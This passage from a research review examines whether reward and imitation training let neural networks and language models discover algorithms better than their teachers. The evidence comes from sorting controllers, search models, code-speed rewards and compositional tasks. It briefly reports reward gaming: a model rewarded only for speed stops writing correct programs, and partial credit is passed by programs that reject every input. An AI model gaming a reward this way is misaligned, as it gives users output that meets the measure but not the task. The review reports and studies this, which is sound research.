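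That requires extracting the procedure from the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for small transformers. They rewrite the network as a program in a language whose operations mirror a transformer's, then remove every part that makes no difference to the results. They accept the program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

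The method often produced a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets, for networks that worked on inputs longer than those in training. It did not succeed for networks that failed on longer inputs. This fits the idea that a shortcut tied to the training lengths has no compact general procedure behind it. But the method also relies on a simplification that tends to hold for networks that generalise, so some of these failures may come from the method itself.

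## Whether rewarding efficiency takes a learned procedure beyond its teacher

If a network can act only by issuing named instructions, anyone can read and count its steps without having to extract the procedure from its weights. Li and colleagues built sorters of this kind, gave them known algorithms as teachers and penalized them for every step. Their experiment is probably the closest published test of Chaubard's claim with a reward for efficiency added.

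### A sorter with four pointers

The sorter is a small network, called the controller, that has no memory and uses four pointers, each marking a place in the list. Before every step it receives 68 yes-or-no inputs that describe how the pointers' positions compare, how the marked numbers compare with each other, and how each marked number compares with its neighbours. It then issues one of 28 instructions. Four swap a marked number with its right-hand neighbour, eight move a pointer one place left or right, and sixteen set one pointer to the position of another. The controller never sees the numbers themselves, so it cannot perform radix sort.

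The controller receives the same 68 facts for a list of any length, which mattered for sorting longer lists. An earlier design gave the network the result of every comparison in the list. After training by imitation on lists of 10 to 20 numbers, it sorted every test list of 10 or 20 numbers but none of the lists of 40. A controller with pointers sorted every test list of 1,000 numbers.

A second interface also lets the controller swap the numbers at any two pointers, call a function and return from it. The controller now receives the current function and its own last instruction as input. These additions raise the number of instructions to 2,096, nearly all of them different ways to fill in a function call, and are enough to express quicksort.

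Each step incurs a fixed penalty, and a run ends when the list is in order or the controller reaches a step limit. Training makes an instruction more probable if the rest of the run went better than expected, and less probable if it went worse. A second term in the loss encourages the controller to imitate a teacher. At every state the controller reaches, the training program computes the teacher's instruction and adds −0.001 × log p to the loss, where p is the probability the controller gave to that instruction. Because this weight is low, the controller can still learn to do better than the teacher.

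This differs slightly from imitating recorded traces, because the teacher's choice is available even in states that its own runs would never reach. The argument from imitation does not cover those states. The controllers also began with random weights, so reward and imitation acted together from the start.

### Each pupil beat its teacher by a little

In the first interface the teacher was insertion sort, and in the second it was quicksort. Li and colleagues also trained a controller without a teacher in each. All of them sorted every test list, with these average numbers of steps:

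| Interface | Sorter | 50 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps only | Insertion sort (teacher) | 1,276 | 501,052 |
| | Its pupil | 1,229 | 500,057 |
| | Learner without a teacher | 1,764 | 748,785 |
| Any swap, function calls | Quicksort (teacher) | 789 | 27,634 |
| | Its pupil | 728 | 25,635 |
| | Learner without a teacher | 1,316 | 502,036 |

Li and colleagues describe the pupils as new algorithms, and report that videos of the runs show behaviour qualitatively different from the teachers'. The step counts suggest a smaller change. Insertion sort's pupil saves 9 steps on ten numbers, 96 on a hundred, 494 on five hundred and 995 on a thousand, or about one step per number at every length. Insertion sort itself uses two steps for each swap, one to move a pointer and one to swap, or about 499,500 steps on a random list of a thousand. Its remaining steps are overhead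 from starting on each new number. The pupil seems to have reduced only this overhead, which saves a fifth of one per cent of the total steps on a list of that length.

The model trained on quicksort took about 7 per cent fewer steps than its teacher on lists of 1,000 numbers and 8 per cent fewer on lists of 100,000. Because the saving stays near a fixed percentage, the model's steps grow at about the same rate as the teacher's. Going from 1,000 numbers to 100,000 multiplies the teacher's steps by 167 and the model's by 165, whereas it would multiply a quadratic sort's by about 10,000. The model's reliability over runs of four million steps is still impressive, since it trained only on lists of 30 to 50 numbers.

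Rewarding efficiency can even make a learned procedure's step count grow faster than its teacher's as lists get longer. In another task, the controller had to find a number in a sorted list, with binary search as its teacher. Binary search checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. On lists of 50, the controller needed 7.0 steps on average and binary search needed 9.2. On lists of 1,000, the controller needed 85.8 and binary search 21.8, and the controller's steps roughly doubled when the list length doubled. The reward came from short lists, where the controller's method did take fewer steps.

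### The floor under neighbour swaps

Li and colleagues prove that no model could have found a sort whose number of steps grows as n log n in the first interface. Their proof builds on the earlier point that a swap of neighbours corrects only one pair, and it covers lists of any length. Call a pair in the wrong order an inversion. A random list of n numbers has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each is an inversion with probability one half, so sorting the list takes at least n(n−1)/4 swaps on average.

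The proof holds whatever the controller's inputs, decision rule or other instructions, provided that only neighbour swaps move the numbers. Even a controller given the finished order in advance would need just as many swaps. The quadratic growth of the model trained on insertion sort therefore follows from the instruction set and is not evidence about the limits of learning.

### The run that would have decided it

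The learner trained without a teacher in the second interface is more informative, because quicksort was available to it and it stayed quadratic. It took 502,036 steps, so close to insertion sort's 501,052 that it was probably still sorting mostly by swapping neighbours. Quicksort would have earned a clearly better score in training, since at 50 numbers, the top of the training range, it takes 789 steps and the learner took 1,316. Li and colleagues had chosen longer training lists for the second interface to give quicksort this advantage, because on ten numbers it takes 88 steps against the learner's 56.

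The learner's failure to find quicksort may be due partly to a bonus used in training, as well as to the missing teacher. Learners without a teacher needed this bonus, which rewarded every step that increased the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order. Apart from discounting, the bonuses add up to the same total on every route to a sorted list, so they shouldn't make a slow sort the best choice. But they immediately reward putting neighbours in order, while quicksort's first swaps move numbers across the list and may earn no bonus for some time. All the controllers that beat quicksort had trained without the bonus.

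The most direct test of Chaubard's claim would train a model to imitate a slow teacher, such as insertion sort or bubble sort, in the rich interface, with function calls available and lists long enough for a faster method to have an advantage. Li and colleagues report no such run in their main results or appendices. They gave the slow teacher the poor interface and the fast teacher the rich one, so their students either couldn't reach a better growth rate or had it from the beginning.

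I doubt that run would succeed easily. Some intermediate changes would reduce the number of steps, as on the worked path from bubble sort to mergesort. By a rough count, a controller that divided 50 numbers once into smaller and larger, as quicksort does, and then insertion-sorted the result would need about 950 steps instead of 1,276. But dividing the list takes about a hundred steps, and the controller has to get most of them right before the division saves any work. The imitation term would also push it towards insertion sort at every state. However, the controller would already be able to sort, so it would not need the bonus for neighbouring pairs.

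A teacher doesn't always help. Li and colleagues also tried the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The teacher was depth-first search, which works through all the possible choices one by one. The learner without a teacher found better solutions than the learner with one, and did as well as depth-first search in a fifth of the steps.

### How far learners get without a teacher

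Learning to sort from reward alone becomes difficult even on very short lists. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers that saw the whole list and could swap only neighbours. A swap that finished the sort earned 1 point, and any other swap lost 0.001. A network counted as perfect if, for every possible arrangement of the list, it swapped two neighbours that were out of order. Among networks that represented each number with more than 16 internal values, 99.2 per cent became perfect on lists of six, which have 720 arrangements, but only 37.4 per cent did on lists of eight, which have 40,320.

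A perfect network sorts every list in the fewest neighbour swaps possible, an average of 7.5 for six numbers and 14 for eight. These networks reached that minimum through reward alone, with no trace to copy, but the minimum grows with the square of the list's length. Their swaps didn't run along the list as in bubble sort, but followed an order that no textbook algorithm prescribes. Inside each successful network, a row of attention weights roughly tracked the order of the numbers, and on about three moves in four the network swapped the neighbours whose weights differed most.

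Yin (2025), in *AlgoPilot*, used a different interface, in which a transformer picks two positions, is told which number is larger, and can swap them. It received 1 point for each swap that moved a smaller number forward and lost 0.3 for each step. The transformer sorted lists of up to ten numbers almost every time and lists of 12 and 14 about 95 per cent of the time, but had no significant success with 16. On the shortest lists it used fewer operations than quicksort does on average. That comparison favours the transformer, because the environment signalled when the list was in order, while quicksort has to finish its comparisons to guarantee that it is.

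Yin could find no pattern in the sorting transformer's steps, so he could not write them as a program. To get a program, he generated 1.5 million random Python functions, each with one loop inside another, and trained a language model on their traces. He then lowered the sorter's reward whenever it took a step to which this language model assigned a low probability. The sorter's traces on eight numbers then differed from bubble sort's by three to five operations. When he gave ten of these traces to GPT-4o-mini, it wrote a correct bubble sort from each.

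The template for the random functions already contains bubble sort, although the paper describes its method as synthesis without human-written programs. The template offers two forms of each loop, and a comparison between any two of seven expressions with one of five tests. If each option is equally likely, about one function in 105 has bubble sort's inner loop and comparison, or about 14,000 of the 1.5 million. The language model was therefore a strong hint towards bubble sort. It was also a hint towards a slow algorithm, because quadratic sorts typically have one loop inside another.

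These experiments show a practical obstacle to finding faster algorithms from scratch. An algorithm that scales better has an advantage only on long lists, and the learners without a teacher often failed well before the lists got long. Li and colleagues avoided this failure with an interface that looks the same at every list length, but their learner's procedure still scaled quadratically.

### Shortening a teacher's search

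In early 2024, two groups tried imitation followed by selection for better attempts on search problems, which leave more room to improve on the teacher than sorting does. "Beyond A*" (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) started from A*, the search algorithm whose traces Valmeekam and colleagues later used for mazes. A* always continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The test problem was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

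The teacher, A*, broke ties at random, so a transformer trained on its traces could produce many different searches for the same puzzle. Lehnert and colleagues sampled several searches for each training puzzle and replaced the recorded trace with any that was shorter and ended in a shortest solution. They then trained the model on the new data, and could repeat the process with the improved model. The resulting model, Searchformer, found a shortest solution to 93.7 per cent of new puzzles and needed up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A*.

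Searchformer clearly outperformed the algorithm it imitated on the measure that its training selected for, but it's less clear that it runs a different algorithm. A* with a better estimate of the remaining moves also explores fewer positions, and it is still A*. Lehnert and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as a way to discover more efficient heuristics, the usual name for such estimates. The model's searches varied in length because the teacher broke ties at random. If A* had broken ties in a fixed way, a perfect imitator would have produced only one search per puzzle, with no shorter one to select.

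Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on traces from twelve search strategies instead of one. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The strategies were deliberately imperfect, and only 57 per cent of their 500,000 traces reached the target. The model trained on these traces solved 51.27 per cent of new problems, while one trained only on ideal solutions solved 25.73 per cent. However, the trace-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the twelve strategies, and it did not predominantly follow any one of them.

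The researchers then improved the model, either by retraining it on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches. The improved models solved 36 per cent of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies could solve. The reinforcement learning penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model, and the model improved further. The limit that Wu and colleagues derived for such penalties holds only while the reference is fixed, so replacing it avoids the limit.

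In Countdown, a model could solve a problem that every teacher failed to solve without having discovered a new procedure. With four numbers there are 24 possible first operations, 12 second ones and 4 third ones, or 1,152 sequences in all, and a program that tried every one would never miss a solution. The teachers failed because they cut their searches short in different ways, so a model that switched between their strategies could succeed where each failed alone. Gandhi and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for new strategies.

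A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), gives the model more help by correcting its failed searches. It finds where a search left the path to a known solution, inserts the next correct step there and discards the rest of the search. The model then continues from that point. This resembles the return to intermediate states in Foster and colleagues' theory, except that the correct step comes from a known solution. The method therefore teaches a model to search better, but it needs solutions in advance, and an algorithm that hasn't been discovered can't supply them.

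### Searching for code instead of steps

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) searched for sorting routines among sequences of low-level processor instructions. According to Liu, it tested each sequence for correctness and measured its efficiency, and some of the routines it discovered were added to LLVM libc++, a C++ standard library. The designers supplied the instructions, the tests and the measure of efficiency, and AlphaDev found more efficient routines for lists of a few numbers. These discoveries are all tuning, because a routine for a fixed number of items has no growth rate to improve.

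Liu's search for Shellsort gaps could in principle have changed how fast the number of operations grows with list length, because its programs have to supply gaps for lists of any length. The search was given Shellsort and an exact count of operations, and it arrived at a ratio of about 2.33177 between successive gaps. Further tuning changed three of the early gaps, so the sequence begins 1, 3, 8, 20, 47, 116, 300, 585.

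Besides a tiny practical gain over the best classical sequences, Liu proves that the number of operations on the worst list of N numbers grows no faster than N^1.0243, apart from logarithmic factors. For decades, the standard bound for short, practical gap sequences had been N^(4/3). To prove the new bound, he had to add gaps larger than 10^1000, which are too large to apply to any real list.

It would be a mistake to credit the reward with this improvement in growth. The search counted operations on lists of at most 100,000 numbers, and the exponent depends on something such counts can't detect. If R is the ratio between gaps, written as a fraction in lowest terms with numerator A, the exponent is

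1 + κ/(1 + κ), where κ = log R / log A

The program happened to store its ratio as a fraction with a 15-digit numerator, which makes κ very small. A ratio of exactly 7/3 differs from it by less than 0.1 per cent, yet the same formula gives an exponent of 1.30. The learned search did find a good ratio, but the low exponent therefore comes mostly from the number of digits in the fraction.

### Paying language models for fast programs

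Language models can write a whole program at once, so they could change how its running time grows with input size by changing a few lines. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for doing this. The models were first trained to imitate worked solutions, then trained on about 1,000 competitive programming problems. They wrote each Python program in one go, without being given its running time.

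As the sorting example suggested, rewarding correctness alone did not improve speed. With Qwen 2.5 32B, 22.2 per cent of answers were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions after 1,000 updates, compared with 21.1 per cent after 10,000. When the reward also required speed, that share rose from 23.4 to 39.6 per cent.

Adding running time to the reward was hard. Programs took an average of 0.088 seconds on the original test inputs, so random fluctuations could hide the difference between two programs. Chambon and colleagues generated much larger inputs, for the same reason that Li and colleagues moved to longer lists. Chambon and colleagues also stopped dividing by the spread of scores in GRPO, because that step can turn a single timing fluctuation into a strong training signal.

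The form of the reward mattered as much. A model rewarded only for speed stopped producing correct programs. When speed and correctness were rewarded separately, fast but wrong programs still received some reward, and correctness fell. The best results came from an all-or-nothing reward for programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions. With this reward, Meta's code model CWM produced such programs 30.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.7 per cent after ordinary training, and its overall correctness stayed at about 70 per cent.

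To find out what the model had learned, Chambon and colleagues took the fastest of 20 attempts by the speed-trained CWM and the fastest of 20 by the ordinarily trained one, on each of 302 test problems. One program was measurably faster on 224 problems, and on 200 of these it was the speed-trained model's. Another language model then compared the two programs and classified the main difference in 174 cases:

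| Why the speed-trained model's program was faster | Share of classified pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster reading and writing of data | 47% |
| Small savings, such as tighter loops or stopping early | 34% |
| Refinement of the algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

Most of the gain came from tuning. The classifier separately judged that the speed-trained model's program had a better growth rate than the ordinarily trained model's in 13 per cent of pairs, compared with 22 per cent for the fastest human programs. On hard problems the speed-trained model's figure rose to 25 per cent, so the reward does sometimes lead to better growth rates, and more often where the obvious solution is slow.

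These shares depend on a judge that identified the faster program only 68 per cent of the time. Chambon and colleagues left out pairs on which it failed too often, and they suspect that those pairs contain more of the interesting changes, because faster input handling is easy to spot. The judge also had to choose one category per pair, so a better algorithm can go uncounted when another change gives a larger speedup. On the pairs it did classify, a manual check found that its verdicts on growth rates were right 94.8 per cent of the time.

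Some of the improvement also comes from producing more reliably the fast programs that the ordinary model could already write. On a second set of problems, the speed-trained CWM's median program beat the ordinary model's in 82.9 per cent of comparisons, but its fastest program beat the ordinary model's fastest in only 66.3 per cent. Sampling the ordinary model 20 times and keeping the fastest program would therefore recover part of the gain without further training.

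The reward depends only on running time, so it cannot distinguish a faster algorithm from faster input handling. Chambon and colleagues suggest feedback that recognises changes of algorithm. Only about two of the 174 pairs fall in the "different algorithm" row, and even those algorithms may have appeared in the large amount of published code the model was trained on.

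## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models procedures they lacked

Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model procedures it lacked, which they call discovery, or only makes it use more reliably what it could already do, which they call sharpening. If it only sharpens, then applying it to a model trained on bubble sort traces brings the model no closer to mergesort, and Chaubard's "never" applies to reinforcement learning as well as to pure imitation.

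### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for sharpening. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and tasks with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version.

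The gap also widened as training went on. These are the scores of one seven-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems kept out of its training:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because they weight problems differently. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts, and training raises the first to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

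Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had missed. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning stays within the bounds of the base model, much as Wu and colleagues' theorem about zero probabilities would suggest.

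The base model does not overtake trained models as uniformly as that conclusion implies. When Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six different algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than it did at 256 attempts on the benchmark MATH500, with 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. On the 821 problems in the table, three of the six were ahead, by at most 0.6 points. The trained models look about equal to the base model, and seem to fall behind it mainly after longer training. Equal performance still counts against discovery, since a model that had learned new methods should solve problems the base model could not.

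They found that a model trained to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did outperform its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation widened what the model could do because the traces came from a model with more knowledge.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model can score well at large k by luck when only its final answer is checked. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the hardest solvable problems of a school-level benchmark, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck doesn't explain these results, and the curves looked the same for programming, where programs have to pass a set of tests, which is very hard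 to do by guessing.

Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, averaged over a whole response. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical responses. But this average can hide a single crucial token. If the base model gives one token in a thousand-token response a probability of one in a million, that token raises the response's perplexity by only 1.4 per cent.

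A more basic difficulty for sorting is that pass@k doesn't measure which method a model uses. A model that replaced bubble sort with mergesort would score 100 per cent before and after the change. The change would show up only where the old method fails, which an experimenter can arrange by limiting the number of comparisons. If a model may make at most 20 comparisons on eight numbers, bubble sort always fails because it needs 28, while sorting two halves and merging them passes because it takes at most 19.

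The only such limit in the benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used is a generous maximum length. Their result is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning, on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, seldom enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It provides little evidence about whether the model uses new methods on problems it could already solve.

### Joining skills the model already has

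Two other works from 2025 reached the opposite conclusion. One introduced ProRL, which continues reinforcement learning for much longer. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that such evidence comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell why a model improved.

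In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller task. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to apply each one. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row. Accuracy on problems with three functions, which were not in the model's training, rose from near zero to about 30 per cent, and accuracy with four functions reached about 15 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same two-function problems had no such effect. The skill also carried over to a second task on which the model had been trained only on single functions.

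The problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so the model is learning to carry out a combination that someone else has chosen. Discovering mergesort requires more, because even a model that could already merge would have to work out that sorting two halves first makes merging useful.

Several groups followed this up in 2026, and their results conflict.

*Composition-RL* (2026) supports Yuan and colleagues. It joins two existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. On chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when trained on the original problems. The scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 78 and 58 per cent. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused the string functions, added new ways of passing results between them,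 and also found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning helped at several depths.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the reverse. Its problems chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the earlier fine-tuning included chains of two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it included only single calculations, reinforcement learning on the same long chains achieved nothing, even though the model could do each calculation. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs from 119 basic operations, a task they initially couldn't do at all. A handful of worked examples taught them to combine operations if the examples couldn't be solved by a shortcut, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts taught nothing. Reinforcement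 learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper programs.

Different starting points might explain much of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two functions, which a model that knows both will sometimes solve by itself. The failed runs in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five, and under GRPO a group of attempts with no success gives no training signal. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent even after 80 million tokens. A warm-up on worked combinations raised the model to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent, using half as many tokens in total. Ma and Anand's result fits less well, since their models could already combine operations when reinforcement learning began.

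The shape of a combination matters as well as its depth. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models produced tree shapes that were absent from their training. They mastered balanced trees, which divide the work evenly between two branches, before lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the work was in the right-hand branch. This is mildly encouraging for the discovery of mergesort, because its tree of splits is balanced.

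### A programming language no model had seen

The most dramatic case for discovery comes from DELTA, a programming benchmark built by Sun and colleagues. It is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. The game's solutions survive only as pictures on old websites. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a text-based programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen a program in that language before.

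The language has two main kinds of instruction. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different place depending on what the colour was, and a painter adds a colour at the back. Here is a program that accepts any red and blue tape on which a blue directly follows a red:

```
START start:
  NEXT look
PULLER_RB look:
  [R] seen_red
  [B] look
PULLER_RB seen_red:
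  [R] seen_red
  [B] end
END end
```

If the tape runs out before the robot reaches the end, the factory rejects it.

The experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles from a family called HAS, in which the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

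Sun and colleagues first rewarded only programs that passed every test. Nothing happened, since every program in every group scored zero.

They then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit has a weakness here, because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. But training with it had made the model more likely to write a complete solution.

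From there, Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the finished model solved nearly all the test puzzles. They call this grokking, a term for a sudden jump in performance after a long plateau.

During the 450-step plateau, the model wrote about 346,000 programs, or 768 per step (48 puzzles with 16 attempts each). At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a correct program turns up about once in 13 steps, and each success makes the next one a little more likely. At 10^−20, the figure from the worked example of ten departures, the model would almost certainly have found no correct program to learn from.

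The best way to reach that starting point depended on the puzzle. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues tried training on easier families first. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate puzzles were about repeating patterns, but got stuck at a low score when they were equally difficult puzzles about reading the tape as a number. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled without a single complete solution. Showing the model its earlier successes or the tests it had failed made the jump happen sooner, but replaying successes slowed the final improvement and feedback on failed tests made training less stable.

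This is strong evidence against the idea that reward can only reinforce what a model already does within a hundred or so attempts. It is less clear whether the model found a new algorithm. The program above tracks how much of the pattern it has matched, and the same method works for longer patterns. It is a finite-state machine, a standard subject in computer science courses, and Qwen3's training data very probably included many descriptions of such machines. Sun and colleagues argue that Manufactoria requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming, but for the HAS puzzles at least, the method seems to have been more familiar to the model than Manufactoria's language.

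### When the familiar method gets in the way

DELTA's other experiments trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After 300 training steps on simple versions of six tasks, it solved 70 to 85 per cent of new problems at the same level, 50 to 75 per cent one level up, 15 to 50 per cent two levels up, and under 10 per cent at the hardest level. On some combinations of two tasks that it had practised separately, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent.

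Performance stayed near zero on the transformative problems, which Sun and colleagues designed to require a different method. In these problems, special starting conditions make an object repeat the same path forever. They may not test only originality, because an accurate enough simulator would follow a repeating path like any other, and some of the failures could be ordinary precision errors.

OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in June 2025, shows a similar pattern and gives more detail on where training helps. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems at a time. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose from 30 per cent by 61 points at the trained levels of difficulty and by 53 points one level higher. On finding the highest common factor of two numbers, training at the two lowest levels raised accuracy at the third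 level from 6 to 10 per cent and left accuracy at the fifth level at 3 per cent.

When the problem required a new strategy, scores often remained at 0 per cent. Scores rose by 10 points in one of the seven settings, but when Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the old approach on easy cases where it happened to work.

In another setting, training lowered accuracy on some problems. The task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built from the others. Training raised accuracy on standard problems by 56 percentage points. On problems meant to require a different method, the untrained model scored 70 per cent and the trained model scored 30 points lower. The most likely explanation, given by Sun and colleagues, is that reward had entrenched a method that worked in training but didn't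 suit the new problems.

These failures look less surprising when the training is compared with that of the successful Manufactoria model, which trained on the kind of puzzle it would face in the test. In the transformative tests, the models trained only on problems that the familiar method could solve, so they never got more reward for using a new one. A model that gets full reward for every list it sorts by bubble sort is in the same position. The results show that practice with one method doesn't spontaneously produce another, but they leave open what would happen if training included the unfamiliar problems and gave partial credit for them.

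### A model whose whole education is known

With Llama or Qwen, a sceptic can always reply that the "new" procedure was somewhere in the training text. The study by Abdulsalam and colleagues removes this objection by training a small transformer from nothing on an invented system of rules. Each rule lets the model replace a letter with a string, or the string with its letter. The task is to reduce a word to a single letter. With the rules nd → q, iq → s and qs → a, the word "ndiq" takes three steps:

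```
ndiq
nd → q     qiq
iq → s     qs
qs → a     a
```

In the first stage, the model trained only on long, aimless chains of single replacements in both directions. In the second, it received a reward if its last letter was correct, whether or not the steps in between followed the rules.

What made the experiment informative was a limit of 256 tokens on the answer. Problems at the lowest difficulty fit within it when solved one rule at a time. Each further level needs one more step than the last, so the plain method no longer fits. This is the kind of limit that turns a wasteful method into a failing one. The base model did badly even with many attempts. Out of 16 problems at each level, it solved:

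| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning on the three lower levels nevertheless enabled the model to solve problems at the top two. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each line the model wrote and see how it solved them.

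It had learned two kinds of shortcut. A macro contraction does several dependent replacements at once, such as turning "qiq" straight into "a". A parallel contraction does independent replacements together, such as turning "ndiq" into "qs" in a single line. Neither occurs in the first stage of training. Early in the second stage, the model mostly improved at single replacements. Macros became more common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single replacements by about update 12,500. Parallel steps came later. The model kept finding new macros throughout, but by the end it mostly reused earlier ones.

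Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then stalled. The model tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation trains the model to repeat that step along with the rest. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so it can train the model to avoid such steps.

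Shortcuts also depended on the first stage of training, in which the researchers varied how often the chains moved towards shorter words. With few such moves, the model never reliably developed shortcuts later. The arrangement of the moves mattered as well as their number. In a control run, the chains contained about as many shortening moves as in a more successful run, but the moves were scattered rather than consecutive, and the model did little better than the one that had seen few. Reinforcement learning could compress a series of steps only if the model had seen such series. For a model trained on sorting traces, developing shortcuts would presumably also depend on whether the traces show long stretches of one operation or isolated fragments.

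### The same test on a language model

In the experiment with invented letters, each macro is a fixed string, so the model might just have memorised the ones that earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens, taught the model to simplify circuits one gate at a time, and then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

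Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit and hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four levels that required shortcuts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a string. The table shows how often it applied each shortcut on new circuits where the shortcut was possible. "XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true, so "Y XOR Y" is always false.

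| Shortcut | Needed during training | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the third row, the model went slightly beyond its training. It had learned to remove a part that always has the same value, and it did so in a case it had never needed to handle. The fourth shortcut works for a different reason, and the model never used it.

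That last row also bears on whether the model recalled the shortcuts from pretraining. The fourth shortcut is the absorption law, which appears in most introductions to logic. If the model had recognised the disguised operations and was recalling known identities, absorption would probably have appeared at least once in eleven chances, but it never did. This isn't conclusive, since the model didn't need absorption in training, but it suggests that the model learned the other shortcuts through practice.

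### Imitating what reward has found

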